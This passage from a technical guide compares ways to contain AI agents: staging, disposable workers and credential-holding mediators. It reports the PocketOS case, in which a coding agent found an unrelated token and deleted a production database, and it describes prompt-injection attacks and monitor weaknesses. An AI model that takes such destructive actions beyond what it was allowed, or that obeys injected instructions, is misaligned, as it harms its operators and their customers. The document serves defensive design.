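| Action | Staged form | Final commit | What can go wrong before the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | A saved draft | Sending the draft | Other people can read the drafts folder |
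| Delete a customer's files | Moving them to a holding area for 30 days | Erasing them | The worker can empty the holding area itself |
| Change a published program | A separate branch | Merging the branch and releasing the program | Creating the branch starts an automatic job that has access to secrets |

Staging protects against a hijacked worker only if the worker cannot perform the commit. A mail token that allows both drafting and sending gives no protection, because the worker can send the draft at once. The worker should have permission only to draft, and the mediator should have permission to send. If the supervisor kills the worker before the commit, the email never goes out, though someone may still need to delete the draft.

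The staged form must also be private. A branch in a public repository has already disclosed its contents, whether or not anyone merges it.

A delay is useful only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose an employee has a 10% chance each day of noticing that some files are missing. The employee would notice about 52% of mistaken deletions within a seven-day holding period and about 96% within a 30-day period. But a customer who has asked the shop to erase personal data may not want it kept for another month, and the shop may have a legal duty to erase it sooner.

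The facts behind a change may alter while it waits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to release a dataset after reading that it passed validation. Before the release, an auditor adds a note, which changes the dataset's version number but not its quality. A failed validation would also change the version number, but it would make the release unsafe. A check that compares only version numbers stops the release in both cases. The final check should therefore test the condition that the action depends on. For example, when the mediator rechecks a waiting refund, it can ignore a new comment in the case file.

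Cordon, the system from Chen and colleagues that holds back a whole task's effects until it can inspect them together, is a broad form of staging. Just before the commit, it lists the planned changes, and it moves files into the real workspace only if they still match the list. If the software crashes partway through, it can use the list to finish the file changes or reverse them. It cannot reverse messages that have already gone out. For those, it records the recipient, the source of the content and the authority for sending it, so that a person can decide how to compensate.

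## Disposal and mediation compared on the same failures

An operator chooses separately how long a worker runs and whether it acts directly or through a mediator. The online shop could run one worker for weeks or start a new one for each complaint. Either way, it could give the worker the payment and mail tokens or make it send requests to a mediator. That gives four designs to compare.

The two direct workers hold the logged-in database connection and one-hour tokens from the original refund example. The supervisor gives the long-lived direct worker new tokens as the old ones expire. The two mediated workers hold no tokens and can reach only the mediator, which sends them one order per case. When a disposable worker finishes, the supervisor kills its whole process group, exports a checked case record and deletes the workspace.

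| Failure | Long-lived, direct | Disposable, direct | Long-lived, mediated | Disposable, mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied token | Works until it expires, and the attacker can copy the next one | Works until it expires | No token to copy | No token to copy |
| Leftover process | Keeps running with the worker's access | Dies with the worker | Keeps running and can send requests | Dies with the worker |
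| Altered workspace | Affects later cases | Gone after the case | Affects later cases | Gone after the case |
| One destructive call | Succeeds if the worker's access permits it | Succeeds if the worker's access permits it | Mediator refuses | Mediator refuses |
| Unwanted disclosure | Many customers' data, to anyone | Many customers' data, to anyone, for two minutes | Earlier customers' data, to the current customer | Current customer's data, to that customer |
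| Mistaken but permitted request | Succeeds, at any size the token allows | Succeeds, at any size the token allows | Succeeds, within the mediator's limits | Succeeds, within the mediator's limits |
| Flaw in the mediator | No mediator | No mediator | Worker can look for it for weeks | Worker has two minutes per case |

### How each design fails

In both direct designs, a copied token works until it expires, even if the supervisor has killed the worker that held it. Disposal still helps a little, because a hijacked disposable worker receives only the tokens for one case, while an attacker who controls the long-lived worker can copy each replacement token as it arrives.

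Disposal matters more for leftover processes. Suppose a hidden instruction in Monday's complaint makes the worker start a background program. In the long-lived mediated design, that program is still running on Tuesday, when the supervisor tells the mediator that the worker has moved to another customer's case. The mediator can't distinguish the program's requests from the worker's own, so it checks them against what Tuesday's case allows.

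Files cause the same trouble even when no process is running. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, resets its environment after each ordinary test so that tests cannot affect each other. It keeps the environment for tests that span several sessions, which lets testers observe altered memory, newly installed skills, changed files and attacks that activate later. A long-lived worker gives an attacker the same opportunities. Mediation limits what the altered worker can do outside, but it does not undo the changes.

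Only mediation helps against a single destructive call. If the database connection permits deletion, either direct worker can delete the orders. The mediator accepts no request to delete orders, so neither mediated worker can delete them.

The shop most needs both disposal and mediation to prevent disclosure. A direct worker can send whatever it reads to any address. The mediator restricts the email to the current customer, but a long-lived worker may still have details from hundreds of earlier cases. An attacker could file a complaint with a hidden instruction to include those details in the reply, and the mediator would allow the email because its address is correct. A disposable mediated worker would have only the attacker's own order to disclose.

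None of the designs stops a plausible mistake, such as refunding a lamp that arrived intact. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes tying every field of an action to evidence and authorisation, but does not claim that this makes the task correct. Human approval has a similar limit, since the monitor in *Agenra* (2026) checks that an approval exists and marks it as used, but does not check whether the reviewer judged correctly. A mediator can still limit the refund to the price of the lamp.

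If the mediator has a flaw, a short lifetime gives each worker less time to find it. This helps against slow probing but does little once the attacker knows the flaw, because a new complaint starts a new worker that can exploit it with one request.

### When a time limit prevents harm

Let *L* be the worker's time limit and *a* the time at which it would send a harmful call, both counted from launch. The limit prevents the call only if

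*L* ≤ *a*.

Killing a worker at 120 seconds therefore cannot stop a deletion that finished at 9 seconds, and neither can a 10-second limit. A 5-second limit might, but if the worker sent the request at 1 second and the service took 8 seconds to carry it out, the deletion could still finish after the supervisor had killed the worker.

The limit also has to leave time for the real work. If the worker sends its last legitimate call at time *u*, the supervisor can stop the harmful call without losing the task only when

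*u* < *L* ≤ *a*.

A time limit can stop a harmful call without also stopping the user's task only if the call comes last, and an attacker has no reason to arrange that. In the INFUSE tests, GPT-5 often carried out injected instructions before finishing the user's task, so a time limit that stopped those steps would have stopped the task too.

Time limits work better against harm that builds up. Suppose an injected instruction takes over the direct refund worker at 30 seconds and makes it issue one 40-dollar refund per second. By 120 seconds, it has issued 90 refunds, worth 3,600 dollars. With a 60-second limit, it issues only 30, worth 1,200 dollars. The same reasoning applies to copying a large database through a slow connection, but not to a command that can delete the whole database at once.

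### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database to one such command on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

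The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Crane reports that the deletion took nine seconds, which doesn't include the agent's earlier work in the session.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their reservations. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane confirmed that the missing data had been recovered. Railway also confirmed the recovery by email for Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

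Crane wrote his statement before the recovery and while in dispute with Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent used a token from the developer's machine and that Railway's API (the interface programs use to send it commands) deleted the volume at once. The two disagree about tokens and backups, which matters for working out what would have helped.

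Killing the worker when the task ended would have changed nothing, since the agent made the call during the task. Even a worker created just to fix the credential problem would have had time to make the call, which needed only nine seconds. Abdelwahab describes the token as long-lived. If it had expired once PocketOS finished changing its domains, Railway would probably have rejected the agent's request.

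A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent decided to do. Crane complains that Railway did not let customers narrow their tokens. Abdelwahab answers that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make this choice obvious. Those options restrict only which resources a token covers, so a token for the production project might still have permitted deletion there. PocketOS also needed a limit on which operations the token allowed. Railway also offers OAuth, which has finer permissions but is meant for outside applications acting for a user.

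**An unreadable secret.** Making the token unreadable to the agent would have stopped the agent from using it. A disposable worker would have helped if the supervisor had started it from a clean image with only the staging code and none of the developer's other files. If the token's file was part of that code, the supervisor would have had to remove it first.

A mediator could have held the token and accepted only requests for staging. It could have refused to delete the volume, or looked it up and shown a person that it held the production database. The agent's command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a reviewer might easily have approved it.

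But a mediator would have made no difference while a working token remained on the disk. Railway's own safeguard had this weakness, because it gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the website, but deletion through the API was immediate. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee explains the safeguard's limit in *Postgress volume lost* (2026).

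Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, keeps them off the disk and offers a fixed set of tools. This setup would have removed the need to keep a token in a file. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so his claim that the setup means an agent cannot go rogue is too strong.

A recent backup under separate control would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have let PocketOS start restoring its data immediately. Crane thought the deletion had also destroyed the regular backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them appear unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. PocketOS could not restore those copies itself, so for more than a day it did not know whether the data still existed. Recovery depended on another company, which is close to what the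 Reversibility Classes call hard to recover.

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it had extended the 48-hour window to the API, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so with this window he would have had time to undo it. The delay works regardless of who requests the deletion, even if it is an agent with a stolen token, provided that the token cannot also cancel the delay.

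In the PocketOS case, changing the worker's lifetime would have helped least. Restricting the token would have prevented the deletion, and a separate backup would have made it much less damaging. Neither measure would have required anyone to predict what the agent would do.

### Why mediation alone is not enough

A mediator has drawbacks of its own, even though the PocketOS case might suggest that it makes disposal unnecessary. The time spent inspecting requests is usually the smallest of these. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the edge of a lightweight virtual machine that adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. Delays are longer when software or a person has to decide an unclear case.

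Refusing every unclear case is faster, but it blocks much useful work. A strict version of Kairos, which refused anything its written policy could not approve, completed 42.7% of harmless tasks. The full version completed 85.1%, compared with 82.7% for an agent with no protection. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the full version reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the strict version was not better by more than ordinary variation.

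The full version of Kairos postpones the decision about whether to keep a change. Suppose a web page tells a coding agent to install a Git hook, a command that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. The hook might be an ordinary part of the setup, so Kairos puts it in a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. If the hook then tries to send out a private key, Kairos blocks the transmission, and a second decision-maker, by default a language model, can discard the hook based on this evidence.

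That language model reads untrusted text and can fall for a prompt injection, so Hempel and colleagues let it decide only the cases that the policy leaves open. This is a reasonable compromise for coding. A person would be a safer choice for a shop's larger refunds, where an attacker gains money from each mistake, as long as the requests are few enough that the person doesn't approve them out of habit.

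Permission can also change while an action waits for a decision. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested agents that lost permission to publish code before they published it. When the publishing service checked only that the code and its destination were unchanged, it carried out all twelve of the revoked writes to production. When it also checked the permission at the moment of publishing, it carried out none. The mediator therefore has to make its final check as part of the action. Compared with a simpler authorisation check, Santos-Grueiro's system added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

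Each of these checks also adds code and services that the operator has to trust. In Santos-Grueiro's design, these include the service that performs the action, the monitor, the policy and every service that certifies a permission or fact. The guarantee does not cover a compromised trusted service, a fact missing from the policy, an action that bypasses the check or information that has already leaked. Kairos likewise assumes that the channels it controls are the only ways out of the virtual machine. It is not designed to prevent harm from the text of the agent's reply to its user.

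An approved intermediary can itself fail. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents in isolated containers reached the internet mainly through flaws in the internal package service they were allowed to use, according to OpenAI's technical report. The Docker Sandboxes flaw was a smaller example, in which a trusted proxy sent keys to the wrong destination.

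A mediator that holds many credentials is also an attractive target. In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway's own systems and decrypted customers' stored variables, the settings where programs often keep passwords and tokens. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at about 100,000, or at most 1.85% of the total. Railway is a hosting company, but a mediator that concentrates credentials carries the same risk. A shop can reduce that risk by using separate mediators for payments and mail, each with only its own token.

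Mediation also does not clean up a long-lived worker. After three weeks of handling complaints, the worker's files may contain old customer data and instructions from several attackers while its requests still look normal. The mediator inspects only what the worker sends, and each file that accumulates increases the chance that a harmful request will look legitimate.

### What it costs to combine them

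Using disposable workers with a mediator removes those leftovers, but the shop has to run both. The launch time is manageable with one worker per case. If each launch takes a second, 3,500 complaints a week add less than an hour of waiting in total. The delay is harder to accept if the shop replaces the worker after every action. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that restoring a prepared environment from a fresh container or a virtual machine snapshot takes from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and describes this as tolerable for occasional resets but too slow at every step.

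Some tasks cannot continue if their worker is replaced. *TenonAgent* (2026) can discard a sandbox between actions and rebuild it later, but only if the agent's conversation and progress are stored outside the sandbox. Each action must also run in a new process, every process it started must have ended, and any files needed later must be in designated folders. If the task needs a background server, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running. The shop can apply the same test when a refund is waiting for approval. If the case meets the conditions, the supervisor can kill the worker and start another once someone has decided.

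When workers keep nothing, the mediator and its ledger have to record which items the shop has refunded and which requests are waiting. Both have to run reliably for years, and the operator cannot clean them by throwing them away. This is a good trade if the ledger stores a few strict fields, but it would be a poor one if the mediator began saving the workers' free-text notes and passing them to later workers.

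The largest drawback of mediation is probably the programming it requires. Someone has to define each request, write its policy, test for ways around it and decide what the supervisor may export. A developer who uses an agent on a personal project with no secrets and a separate backup may reasonably skip the mediator, but a shop that pays out money in response to messages from strangers should use one.

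### Choosing direct or mediated access

Few operators need to mediate everything. The following rule assumes a disposable worker and a workspace that the supervisor discards after each task.

| Type of action | Access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Direct | Read-only, limited to the data for this task, with no request to an outside site |
| Local edit | Direct | Inside the discarded workspace, with checks on anything the supervisor exports |
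| Compensable action | Direct if the worst total cost is acceptable, otherwise mediated | The operator has tested the remedy, and something outside the worker enforces the limit |
| Irreversible action | Mediated only | The mediator holds the credential and checks the exact action as it performs it |

Fetching a web page counts as an outside action because the address can carry stolen data. Writing to a shared folder also counts as one, since other programs may use the file before the supervisor checks it.

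For compensable actions, the operator should work out the worst case across all workers. Suppose the agent can book a courier to collect a broken item, and cancelling a booking costs 5 dollars. A token that allows two bookings limits the loss from one hijacked worker to 10 dollars. If an attacker could send 100 false complaints before anyone noticed, and each hijacked one worker, the total loss would be 1,000 dollars. A shop that could not accept that loss should have the mediator make the bookings and apply a daily limit.

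Kairos's treatment of outside effects helps decide when the mediator has to act. If the worker needs the answer to continue, as when it fetches a page, the mediator must decide before sending the request. If the answer would only confirm success, the mediator can hold the request and let the worker continue with a temporary reply. It must also hold anything that depends on that reply, or a customer might get an email confirming a refund that the mediator later refuses.

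In the refund example, the worker can read its one order and edit the case file directly, but the refund and the email go through the mediator. The refund is not reliably compensable because the shop cannot count on recovering money from a dishonest recipient. If the operator does not know what a tool can do, the operator should treat the tool's actions as irreversible until someone has tested them. Before relying on these assignments, the operator should revoke old tokens left in the worker's files and settings.
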